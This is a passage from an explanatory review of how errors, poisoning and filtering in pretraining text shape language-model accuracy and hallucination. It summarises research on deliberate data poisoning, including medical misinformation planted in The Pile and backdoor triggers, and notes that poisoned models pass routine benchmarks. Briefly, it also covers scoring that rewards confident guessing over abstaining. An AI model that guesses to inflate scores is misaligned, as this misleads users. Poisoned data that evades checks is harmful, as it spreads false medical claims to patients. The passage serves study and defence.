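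Researchers usually test such a model by comparing the probability of the correct answer with that of one wrong answer. This overstates how strongly the model favors the correct answer whenever an error can take several forms. Suppose a model has learned that half of all solutions are wrong, but cannot predict which of ten possible errors will appear. It gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each error 5%. The correct answer is ten times as likely as any single error, even though the ten errors have a combined probability of 50%.

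Krestnikov's corrected measure adds up the probabilities of all the wrong answers that the error generator could have produced:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + total P of all possible wrong answers)

A model that only reproduces the frequencies in the corpus scores exactly 50%, however many forms the errors take.

With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters ranked the correct solution above the wrong one in 87.4% of pairs, but its corrected share was 59.0%. Training had therefore favoured the correct answers by nine points above chance, rather than the 37 implied by the pairwise test. Three smaller models scored 72% to 89% on the pairwise test but showed no preference by the corrected measure. Small models also assign some probability to answers that never appeared in training, which lowers their corrected share and could hide a slight preference.

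With the single false rule, the share was between 43.5% and 48.8% at every size. It fell just short of 50% mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter, and models give shorter strings more probability. Apart from this length effect, the models learned the false mathematics about as readily as the true mathematics.

Another experiment shows how badly the pairwise test can mislead. When Krestnikov used two false rules instead of one, pairwise accuracy rose from 47% to 79%, but the corrected share stayed at 48%. In the first version of the paper, Krestnikov took the rise as evidence that training favours whichever set of answers is easier to compress, but he withdrew that claim in the revised version.

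False statements are more likely to become a model's answer when they agree, because a model often outputs its most probable answer. Suppose 100 pages give the height of a tower, and 40 are right and 60 are wrong. If the 60 wrong pages all give different figures, a model that matches these frequencies assigns 40% to the right height and 1% to each wrong one, so its most probable answer is correct. If the 60 pages all copied one source, the model assigns 60% to the same wrong height, so its most probable answer is wrong.

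Krestnikov's models fit this pattern. When generating solutions by taking the most probable token at each step, the 86-million-parameter models trained with random errors solved 52.8% of test problems, and those trained with the false rule solved 35.5%.

The models also tolerated random errors when these outnumbered correct solutions. With four random errors for every correct solution, the correct answer's share was 36%, compared with the 20% expected from frequency alone. A consistent error had more influence when it was in the majority. When the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the model ranked the false solution above the correct one in 72% of pairs. When it supplied 80%, that figure rose to 90%.

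### Errors that a model can predict

Many real errors follow a pattern that depends on the case, so they are neither random nor identical. For example, annotation software may give every distant relative of an enzyme an overly specific name. Krestnikov imitated this with arithmetic problems and larger models, from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. In one corpus, each wrong answer was the correct product plus one of ten fixed amounts, determined by the last digit of one number in the problem. In another, the rule for the error depended on all the numbers in the problem, and no model learned it.

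| How the corpus chose the wrong answer | Correct answer's share |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| By a rule that no model learned | 53.2–56.1% |
| By a rule based on one digit | 43.1–44.7% |
| By one false rule for every problem | 49.3–50.7% |
| No wrong answers | 96.4–99.0% |

Errors that followed a rule too complicated for the models had the same effect as random ones. The effect of an error therefore depends on whether the model can predict it, and a larger model may be able to predict errors that a smaller one cannot.

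The low share in the third row is harder to interpret. In the 474-million-parameter model, the correct answer still held 65% of the probability split between it and the wrong answer that the rule selects. Its overall share fell below half because the model also gave probability to other wrong answers. Whether the model shifted towards the false rule or just became less sure of its arithmetic can't be determined from Krestnikov's saved data.

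The correct answer also beats some consistent errors. In the 86-million-parameter model, its share was 55.6% when a false rule changed only the first multiplication and left the rest of the solution correct. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this result.

The result for consistent errors also held on ordinary prose. Krestnikov altered Wikipedia paragraphs consistently, changing every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo". He then trained models on an even mix of real and altered text. On new paragraphs, the models ranked the real version higher 45.9% to 48.7% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

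### Why true statements help predict other true statements

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that true statements tend to appear near true statements, and false ones near false ones. For example, a web page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A model that recognizes the first claim as false can better predict the second. Training would then reward the model for tracking whether a page is reliable, even though its training penalty does not depend on whether statements are true.

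They tested the idea on artificial data in which each example states two facts. Either both are correct, or random answers replace both. If a share ρ of the examples is true, a model that can tell which kind it is reading saves up to this many bits when it predicts the second fact:

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

The saving is one bit when half the examples are true and only 0.08 bits when 99% are, but the smaller saving was still enough for a one-layer model to learn to tell true examples from false ones. Trained on 99% true examples, the model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, and at that stage it predicted the correct answer even in false examples. After about 7,500 batches, a simple classifier could suddenly read from the model's internal state whether the first fact was true. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the correct second answer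 whenever the first was false.

This signal still emerged when 99.9% of the examples were true, but not when all of them were. A developer who removed every falsehood might therefore produce a model that cannot recognise one. However, no real filter is that thorough, and the evidence comes from tiny models and artificial data.

Ravfogel and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B, a model pretrained on ordinary text. When two false sentences came before a question instead of two true ones, the probability of the correct answer fell by a factor of 4.55. Shifting the model's internal state in the direction that separates true statements from false ones tended to make the correct answer more probable, even after false sentences.

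Showing that falsehoods cluster in real text is harder. Ravfogel and colleagues analysed labels on 71,274 events in 2,913 news articles and counted 2.1% of the events as false. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a planned strike did not take place would count as containing a false event. The clustering may therefore have little to do with unreliable articles.

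The theory also equates truth with the answer that appears most often in training. If most pages repeat a misconception, the model would learn to treat it as true and could treat a page that corrects it as unreliable. The mechanism should therefore help with falsehoods that the rest of the corpus contradicts, but not with imitative falsehoods.

### How much false text it takes

In experiments on pretrained models, a falsehood usually has to replace a true answer that the model has already learned. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka's *Layer of Truth* (2026) continued pretraining four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on text about 52 well-established facts. Each passage gave either the true answer or one plausible false answer, such as "tiger" for the fastest land animal. The passages imitated news reports, encyclopedia articles, forum posts and other styles.

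When 10% of the passages were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. This rose to 27% to 33% when half the passages were false, and to over 55% when at least 90% were. The 7-billion-parameter model reached the highest rate, about 64%, so size did not protect against false answers. Unclear answers stayed at roughly 25% to 35%, which means false answers mostly replaced correct ones. Early in this training, the models could also justify the false answers fluently, for instance by explaining that helium has four protons.

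These percentages are the share of statements about a fact that were false. They are not shares of a normal corpus, because the training text covered only the tested facts. A falsehood about an obscure subject could make up 10% of the relevant text with very few pages.

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular public training corpus, by replacing some of its text with AI-generated medical misinformation. Replacing 0.001% of the tokens, or one in 100,000, made the resulting models more likely to produce harmful medical errors, according to NYU Langone, the hospital where the project's leader works. The attack targeted particular medical topics, so the misinformation could make up far more than 0.001% of the training text on those topics.

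Other research on deliberate poisoning, which Krestnikov cites, found that attackers need nearly the same number of documents for a large corpus as for a small one. But those attacks attach a behaviour to a rare trigger phrase, and the corpus has no truthful text about what that phrase should do. When a planted claim contradicts something the corpus already covers, the amount of correct text should matter more.

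Standard tests can miss this damage. Halfacree reports in *Don't Trust Doctor LLM* that the corrupted medical models matched clean ones on the benchmarks developers routinely use. Churina and colleagues found that TruthfulQA scores changed little in most of their runs, probably because a broad test contains few questions on the altered facts. A developer therefore cannot infer from a high overall score that a corpus is free of a particular falsehood.

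Alber and colleagues suggest checking the model's medical statements with a program that compares them to a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between terms, such as a drug and the disease it treats. The program caught 91.9% of the harmful content, but that figure does not measure how many true statements it also flagged. A correct claim would presumably fail if it were too new or obscure to be in the graph, so the check has the same coverage problem as any curated database. But it can use the graph's explicit links, which are lost when a developer turns database entries into training text.

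### False answers and the decisions built on them

A model that gives a false answer to a direct question may not use that answer elsewhere. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) further trained eight models, with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, on text that included 1,000 statements per country naming the wrong capital, such as Berlin for France. For comparison, they trained copies of each model on matching text with the right capitals. In direct tests, the models trained on false text ranked the wrong capital above the right one in 95.8% to 100% of cases.

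The researchers then used the models' answers to play a game with eight city cards, which always included the true capital and the false one. A fixed program asked seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four listed cities, and picked the card that best fitted the answers. It picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with the truthfully trained models.

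The design of the tests explains part of this gap. The direct test compares only two cities, so even a slight preference for the wrong one counts as a failure, while the program picks the false capital only after two or three wrong answers. But the smallest model had also learned the false sentence much better than it had learned to use the false fact, and this showed in single answers. On a question that separated the true capital from the false one, it favoured the false side 42.4% of the time, against 27% to 29% after truthful training.

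The damage also went beyond the false capital. The program's rate of choosing the right card fell by 3.3 to 26.4 percentage points for all eight models, because a mixture of answers that fit Paris and answers that fit Berlin can point to a third city. Some facts that passed the direct test still led to wrong choices in the game.

Models can also repeat the gist of real misinformation while getting its details wrong. During Australia's bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. Police had taken legal action against 183 people for fire-related offences, but had charged only 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on these posts, on corrected versions or on unrelated text. Models trained on the false posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with three after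 training on the corrected posts and one after unrelated text. Only seven of the 15 answers gave the number 183, so a search for that number would have missed the other eight, some of which gave 13, 18 or 133.

In another experiment, the researchers varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that described the correct 24 people as "arrested for arson" led to arrest claims in 58% of responses, while passages that described people as charged over the fires led to none, whichever number they used. A fact-checker who verified only the numbers in such posts would leave in the wording that leads to false answers.

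Correcting a model after training worked only partly. In one experiment, researchers trained models on text in which false statements about capitals had replaced the true ones, then trained them on the true capitals. Afterwards the models ranked the right capital first in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but in the game the program picked the right card only 10.8% of the time, less than the 12.5% expected from guessing. It reached 88.4% with models that had received the same correction but had never seen the false statements, and 82.7% with corrected models that had seen the false statements alongside true ones. These results come from one small model and three runs per condition, but they are a reason to remove known errors before training instead of relying on corrections later.

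### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

Outside experiments, researchers can rarely follow an error from a particular page into a model. They have come close with "vegetative electron microscopy", a technique that does not exist. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces the phrase to two 1950s papers in *Bacteriological Reviews*. The journal printed its text in two columns, and scanning software read across the gap, joining "vegetative" on the left to "electron microscopy" on the right.

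A separate mistake produced the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" again decades later. Two Iranian papers used it in English captions and abstracts in 2017 and 2019. The intended term was apparently "scanning electron microscopy", a common technique, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. By April 2025, 22 papers contained the nonsense phrase.

Peer review did not keep the phrase out of published papers. Springer Nature retracted one paper in 2024 over several concerns, including compromised peer review and nonstandard phrases, according to Retraction Watch (2025). Elsevier at first defended another, whose editor accepted the phrase as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the paper was about cellulose made by bacteria. Elsevier later issued a correction.

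Snoswell and colleagues tested whether language models had learned the phrase by giving them snippets of the original papers to continue. The earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not produce "vegetative electron microscopy", but GPT-3 consistently did, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still produced it. Based on what is known about each model's training data, the researchers concluded that the phrase most likely came from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages.

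The bad scans, the papers and the models' completions are all documented, but the links between them are less certain. If a model completes a snippet of a scanned paper with the scan's next words, it has learned that text, but this does not show that it would suggest the phrase to a scientist writing about a microscope. The translation error can explain the two early papers without any AI. The increase in the 2020s may come from language models or from paper mills, which are businesses that sell fake research papers and often reuse text. Retraction Watch reports that one of the papers matched an advertisement selling authorship.

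Deleting every document that contains the phrase would also remove the articles explaining that it is nonsense. A filter that favoured peer-reviewed papers would keep the nonsense, along with the mistaken papers on SIRT5, and might discard the blog posts that exposed the phrase.

### Do scattered errors wash out in real text?

The history of protein databases suggests that a model might tolerate scattered errors but learn systematic ones. The evidence that models learn systematic errors is fairly strong. Krestnikov's small models learned consistent falsehoods from their training text. Such falsehoods also changed the answers of pretrained models with up to 48 billion parameters and produced the misconceptions that GPT-3 repeated. The largest commercial models may be less susceptible to them after further training, but none of these experiments shows that pretraining removes them.

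The idea that scattered errors cancel out has much less support. Krestnikov made the only controlled measurement, using synthetic mathematics and models of up to 3.08 billion parameters, and found an advantage for correct answers of only about three to nine points. Krestnikov also tried random substitutions in Wikipedia text, but could not calculate the corrected share because there were too many possible wrong versions. Nobody has shown the effect in a full-scale model trained on web text.

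The tower example gives a better reason to expect it, because scattered errors split the probability among different wrong answers. But this works only if several pages cover the same fact and enough of them agree on the right answer. If a corpus mentions the tower only once and gets its height wrong, it has no correct figure to outweigh the error.

Systematic database errors should worry a developer who trains on them more than scattered ones. A curator who misreads one paper in 60 makes scattered mistakes, and a model may give many of them little weight when other text describes the same protein correctly. But when software assigns every member of an enzyme family a more specific function than the evidence supports, the model can learn that pattern and extend it to new proteins. Copying can also make a scattered mistake systematic, as it did when thousands of entries inherited a single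 curator's guess about a yeast enzyme.

An error rate alone is therefore a poor guide to which sources to exclude. Suppose experts check 400 pages from each of two websites and find 40 errors on each. If one site has 40 unrelated errors and the other repeats the same false claim 40 times, the second is probably more dangerous to a model but also much easier to fix.

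## Why a model trained only on accurate text would still make errors

If experts removed every false statement from a pretraining corpus, a model trained on the rest would have no myths to repeat. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, such a model would still hallucinate, meaning it would produce plausible falsehoods. Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can't infer the ones its corpus leaves out. It can learn spelling rules from examples and apply them to new words, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays.

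### Generating a statement and judging one

The proof compares the task of generating a valid statement with the task of deciding whether a given statement is valid. In the second task, half the examples come from the training text, which is assumed to be error-free, and half are plausible errors picked at random.

Any language model can do the judging task, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If there are |E| possible errors, the model accepts a statement when its probability is above 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

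generation error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid statements, so |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model generates statements above the threshold and how often they occur in real text.

The model can misjudge a statement in two ways:

- It accepts an error. The model then generates that error with a probability above 1/|E|. The judging task presents each error with a probability of only 1/(2|E|), so the mistake adds at least twice as much to the generation error rate as to the misjudgement rate.
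- It rejects a valid statement because its probability is too low. A calibrated model generates low-probability statements as often as they occur in real text. Valid ones can account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, so the rest must be errors.

Pretraining tends to make δ small, because whenever δ is not zero, scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down together can reduce the training penalty. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, though less so after later training. A model that always outputs "I don't know" or only recites its training documents makes no errors, but it is bad at predicting new text.

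### The singleton rate

For facts without a pattern, Kalai and colleagues estimate the error rate from the corpus itself. A question is a singleton if exactly one training example answers it, not counting examples that reply "I don't know". With N training examples in total:

singleton rate = number of singletons / N

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives an example in which 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, so a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The 20% is a share of mentions, not of people. If 100 documents each give one birthday, and 20 of them are about people who appear nowhere else, the share is 20% even if the other 80 are all about Einstein. The predicted error rate also gives more weight to people whom documents mention often.

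The share of singletons indicates how much the corpus is missing, even if the model answers questions about the singletons correctly. If a fifth of the documents concern someone who appears only once, about a fifth of any further documents would probably concern someone new. Kalai and colleagues credit this estimation method to Alan Turing.

The full bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

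error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the number of wrong answers to each question, which is 364 for birthdays. The theorem assumes that each question has one correct answer, written in only one way, and that these answers are random and independent of each other. It also assumes that the training text is true, and Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when it is not.

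A low singleton rate does not guarantee accuracy. Country capitals appear many times in a corpus, and models rarely get them wrong. But models have often invented references, even though web pages mention most books and articles repeatedly. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model itself may cause these errors, since a database of titles built from the same text would be more reliable.

### Removing half the documents

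A filter could increase errors by raising the singleton rate, even if everything it keeps is true. Suppose a corpus has 10 million documents that each give one correct birthday. Two million people appear once, two million appear twice and 400,000 appear ten times. A strict quality filter then removes half the documents, without regard to whose birthday they give.

Half of the people who appeared once no longer appear in the corpus. Of those who appeared twice, about a quarter keep both mentions, half keep one, and a quarter lose both.

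| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 10 million | 5 million |
| People who appear once | 2 million | 2 million |
| People who appear more than once | 2.4 million | 0.9 million |
| People who have vanished | – | 1.5 million |
| Singleton rate | 20% | 40% |

The number of singletons stays the same because as many people drop from two mentions to one as drop from one to none. But the corpus is half the size, so the singleton rate doubles. The deleted documents confirm the new estimate, since 2 million of the 5 million are about people who no longer appear in the corpus.

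For a perfectly calibrated model, the theorem gives a minimum error rate of about 15% before the cut and 34% after it. If the original corpus had also contained false birthdays, the filter would have been worthwhile only if removing them prevented more errors than losing the facts caused.

The damage depends on which documents the filter removes. If it deletes only pages with wrong birthdays, the corpus loses no correct pages. If it also deletes 5% of the correct pages, the singleton rate rises only from 20% to 22%.

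A developer could also delete surplus copies. Cutting the 400,000 best-known people from ten mentions each to two would shrink the corpus by about a third without losing anyone. The singleton rate would rise to 29%, but it would no longer validly estimate what is missing, because the method assumes the documents are an independent random sample. Dropping a whole subject is also harmless if nobody will ask the model about it.

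### Does repeating facts help?

A real model may need some of those surplus copies. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the theory on very simple models that predict each item in a film record from the one before it. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. This is consistent with the theorem because miscalibration also increased.

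They then trained four small language models on invented biographies, repeating some of the examples. In the smallest model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucinations by about 40%. The two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, improved by only 8% to 10%, and only when the repetition came first. Repetition at the end made them worse. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reran the experiment with the simple models and found a modest, uneven benefit.

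These results are a reason not to remove every duplicate automatically, but they are too limited to show how many copies to keep. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts too often.

Limited memory could cause errors even if the corpus covered every fact. Guo and Li (2026) prove in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* that when a model has too little capacity to store a set of random facts, the most efficient strategy is to give some false statements high confidence. On this account, a smaller corpus might help, since the model would have fewer facts to store.

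Another reply concerns the assumption that facts have no pattern. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) assume that all statements outside the training text are equally likely to be true. They prove that any model that produces such statements will very probably produce false ones, whether or not it is calibrated, and that more data alone doesn't prevent this. But scientists can often tell which untested ideas are plausible. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) therefore allow some unseen statements to be more likely to be true than others, and conclude that rare facts contribute to models' discoveries as well as their errors.

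Researchers trained two open models to propose chemical formulas and varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once. As that share rose, the models more often found materials that entered the database after the training data was collected. In a separate test on materials from the original database, a higher share led one model to produce more correct new formulas but also more wrong ones. A developer who kept only frequently repeated facts might therefore reduce errors but also lose some correct guesses about new cases.

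### Common facts that crowd out rare ones

*PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) argues that factual errors come mainly from the uneven frequency of facts, not from noisy data. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 times as many statements that brand A's shoes are red as statements that brand B's are blue. A model trained on it may learn that shoes are red whatever the brand, even though the corpus includes the correct fact about brand B.

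The researchers found signs of this when they asked a model what Yungay, a town in Peru, is the capital of. The correct answer, Yungay Province, ranked 29th among the model's 50 most probable answers. Their method collects common wrong answers, then trains the model to make them less probable and the correct answer more probable. It also continues ordinary next-token training on the correct facts.

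On PopQA, a question set mostly about obscure subjects, the full method raised the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 13% to 38%. Ordinary training on the correct facts alone reached 30%, so most of the gain came from showing the model rare facts more often. But ordinary training lowered Llama3-8B's accuracy from 24% to 13%, while the full method raised it to 50%. The researchers trained the models on PopQA's own facts, so these scores measure how well the models memorised what they had just seen. The Qwen3 model's score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 72% to 66%.

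The study supports the view that rare facts need extra attention. It does not show that frequency matters more than false text, because the researchers did not vary the amount of false text. In other experiments, varying that amount changed models' answers. A curator who only deletes bad pages would still leave the pages that mention brand B's shoes outnumbered, and deleting one of those few pages would make the imbalance worse.

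### Scoring that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues also argue that the way models are tested after pretraining favors guessing. Developers can train a model to admit uncertainty, but most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing a birthday at random therefore earns an average of 1/365 of a point more than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

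The revised version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%.

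Kalai and colleagues propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in each question. If a wrong answer costs L points and the model's answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × L

Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses L points, and abstaining scores zero. If a model has probability p of being right, answering has a positive expected score only when p is greater than L/(1 + L), which is 75% for a penalty of three points. With that penalty, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all scored below zero on SimpleQA, worse than a program that always abstained.

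The researchers also tried a safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. It lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. But when errors carried a one-point penalty, the safeguard raised the model's score from 0.05 to 0.28.

Changing the pretraining text does not change this incentive. If two developers started with the same corpus, the one who optimised for accuracy alone would probably get a model that guesses more. But Kalai and colleagues did not train models under different scoring rules, so it is unclear how many of today's errors the scoring causes.

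### Leaving a field blank

A database curator who lacks evidence can leave a field blank, as Swiss-Prot's curators did with DENND1B and asthma. Kalai and colleagues point out that a question-answering system could similarly avoid hallucinations by looking up a fixed set of questions in a database, using a calculator for arithmetic and replying "I don't know" to everything else.

A pretrained language model has no equivalent of a blank field in a database. Its probabilities for what follows "was born on" add up to one even if the corpus never mentioned the person. To abstain when it should, the model needs an internal signal of how likely its answer is to be correct, and it must have learned to act on it. GPT-4's calibration suggests that pretraining can provide much of this signal.

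A model rarely learns from accurate text when to say "I don't know." Writers who don't know someone's birthday usually leave it out, so the text contains few admissions of ignorance. The few that appear depend on what the writer knew rather than what the model knows. A forum user may write that they have forgotten Einstein's birthday, but a model that has read the date hundreds of times should still give it.

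Adding more "I don't know" examples to the corpus does not remove the problem, because the theorem already covers corpora that contain them. A calibrated model abstains about as often as its training text does, so it will still answer many questions about people who don't appear in that text. It could avoid errors by answering only the questions it had seen, but δ would then equal the share of answers missing from its corpus, and pretraining pushes δ towards zero.

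Developers therefore have to teach models to abstain mainly after pretraining, when they can test what a particular model knows. Liu and colleagues object that this hides gaps in knowledge without filling them, and that models can start to refuse too often. But a refusal is still better for the user than an invented birthday.

A model with less knowledge can sometimes abstain more easily. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a small model with no knowledge of Māori, which can decline every question in the language, while a model with some knowledge of it has to estimate its confidence each time. A developer who can't cover a subject well might therefore do better to leave it out than to keep a few scattered pages, provided later training teaches the model to decline questions about it.

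## What selecting the training text does to accuracy and capability

Developers of language models discard most of the web text they collect, and many experiments have compared ways of choosing what to keep. Nearly all of these experiments measure skill, meaning scores on benchmarks such as exam questions, arithmetic and programming tasks. A few measure recall, the share of specific facts that a model can state correctly. Hardly anyone has measured how filtering affects truthfulness.

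### How developers filter web text

Most web corpora start with Common Crawl. Software extracts the text of each page and applies simple rules, such as keeping only pages in English or rejecting pages with repeated lines. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) measured how much of a sample of Common Crawl survives some common filters.

| Filter | Text that remains |
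|---|---|
| At least two common words, such as "the" or "of" | 50.4% |
| Little repetition | 45.3% |
| English only | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb: the rules above and similar ones | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline: RefinedWeb plus deduplication and a classifier | 2.1% |

Rules like these also remove good text. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes one that rejects pages with too few letters. It is meant to catch garbled text but also deletes pages full of mathematical formulas. *CuraWeb* drops five rules, including one that removed very long documents such as technical specifications, and lowers the minimum length from 50 words to 25 to keep short pages that contain useful facts.

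In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) remove duplicate documents, counting two as duplicates if they share more than 90% of their 20-word sequences. This limits how often a model is trained on a false page that other sites have copied whole, but it misses a false claim that different writers repeat in their own words.

Copying can also be a sign of useful text. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) compares models with 7 billion parameters, each trained on 138 billion tokens sampled in different ways from DCLM-Baseline. The test was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing scores 25%. A model trained on a plain random sample, in which widely copied pages were more likely to appear, scored 42.2%. Removing all duplicates before sampling lowered the score to 28.5%. A model trained only on pages that had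 at least seven copies, with one copy of each kept, scored 40.0%, even though this left out over 96% of the documents. The number of copies is better evidence of usefulness than of accuracy. People seem to copy pages that are worth reading, but annotation software also copied the wrong reaction of a yeast enzyme thousands of times.

The last step is usually a classifier. Developers collect examples of text they want and a random set of web pages, then train a small program to tell the two apart. For DCLM-Baseline, the wanted examples came from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms and from OpenHermes, a collection of instructions and answers. For FineWeb-Edu, another popular corpus, developers asked a language model to rate pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They then trained a smaller model to imitate the ratings and kept pages that scored at least 3.

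Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show what a perfectly trained classifier of the DCLM type would calculate. For a document x, the score is:

score = P(x in the wanted set) / (P(x in the wanted set) + P(x on the web))

A document that is ten times as probable in the wanted set as on the web scores 10/11, or about 0.91. The formula doesn't measure truth, so a false page gets a low score only if it looks different from the wanted examples.

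Classifiers are popular because they are cheap. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) used about 90,000 graphics-processor hours to label 24 trillion tokens by topic, complexity, quality and other attributes. At $3 an hour, that would cost $270,000. Expert curation of a 15-trillion-token corpus, at the price Karp calculated for EcoCyc, would cost more than a million times as much. Simpler classifiers are even cheaper. *MiniCPM4* (2025) puts the time for 15 trillion tokens at under 1,000 hours on a server with 80 ordinary processors.

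### Quality scores follow style

A classifier might still favour accurate pages if accurate writers tended to share a style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested how much style alone affects classifier scores. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 random web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and scores from two similar classifiers rose by about 0.4. Depending on the classifier, 5% to 7% of the pages moved from failing to passing.

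Some of the rewritten pages may have deserved a higher educational score, because a clear structure helps readers. But rewriting a false page in an encyclopedic style does not make it true, so a measure of truth would not have risen as the educational score did. The rewriting model may also have introduced mistakes.

The ratings that the classifier learned from may also be too high. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked students to rate 100 pages using the same instructions as the language model, and the students' scores were on average 0.77 points lower than the model's. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed a lot after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary pages.

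Nait Saada and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They filtered web text using several sets of examples of the text they wanted, then trained models with 350 million parameters on the results. Stricter filters generally improved the models' scores on school science questions. But the models often became worse at predicting the wanted text itself, so the filter had not simply found more text of the same kind. This happened because the filter's formula favours documents that are rare on the web over documents that are typical of the wanted set. The researchers describe the resulting "quality" as closer to similarity in style or subject.

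They also found that filtered web text can be better for training than the text used to build the filter. They built a wanted set large enough to train on without repetition, and a model trained on it scored 50.1%. A model trained on the top 1% of web text, selected using the same set, scored 53.8%. They recommend using small trusted collections to train filters rather than models, because such collections lack variety.

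If a developer trained a classifier to select text, using the expert-checked papers behind Swiss-Prot as the wanted examples and random web pages as the unwanted ones, it would mostly learn to recognise biology papers. To learn anything about accuracy, it would need true and false documents on the same subjects and in the same style. Curators are well placed to supply such pairs because they already read papers that contradict one another, such as the mistaken 2009 paper on SIRT5 and the 2011 papers that corrected it.

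Filters also discard true statements. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) builds a test from pages that DCLM's classifier rejects. Its questions cover facts that only a few web documents support, including some on which independently verified sources conflict. Deleting such pages leaves even fewer documents to support rare facts, which is the risk the singleton argument predicts.

### What filters do for skill

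*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2024) was one of the first systematic comparisons of ways to select training text, using models with 1.5 billion parameters. Filtering for quality improved performance on nearly all the tasks tested, even though it left less text to train on. Filtering out toxic text made performance worse.

Later filters produced larger gains. In its developers' tests, FineWeb-Edu's filtering raised the MMLU score of a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on 350 billion tokens from 33% to 37%, and its score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly from DCLM-Baseline, reached 64% on MMLU. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 models trained on 172 billion filtered tokens did better across eight common tasks than models trained on randomly selected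 text.

The improvement is uneven, however, and some filters make a model worse at broad knowledge. In *Unlocking Latent Value*, Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026) labelled web pages by several attributes and trained models on different selections of text from just below the best quality tier. They measured each model's loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions, which is lower when the model gives those answers a higher probability. Their best filter kept 10.3% of the text, selecting pages that required some education and reasoning and would not go out of date. It reduced the loss by 18% on a mathematics benchmark but only 2% on MMLU. Training on unfiltered text from the best tier still gave a better result on MMLU.

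Two other strict filters raised the MMLU penalty by more than 5%, which Varshney and colleagues attribute to lost breadth. Keeping only text without local or cultural references also slightly lowered MMLU scores, because the exam covers law, social science and regional history. The researchers suggest using broad text early in training, when a model is building up its knowledge, and strictly filtered text later.

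### The cost of leaving out ordinary pages

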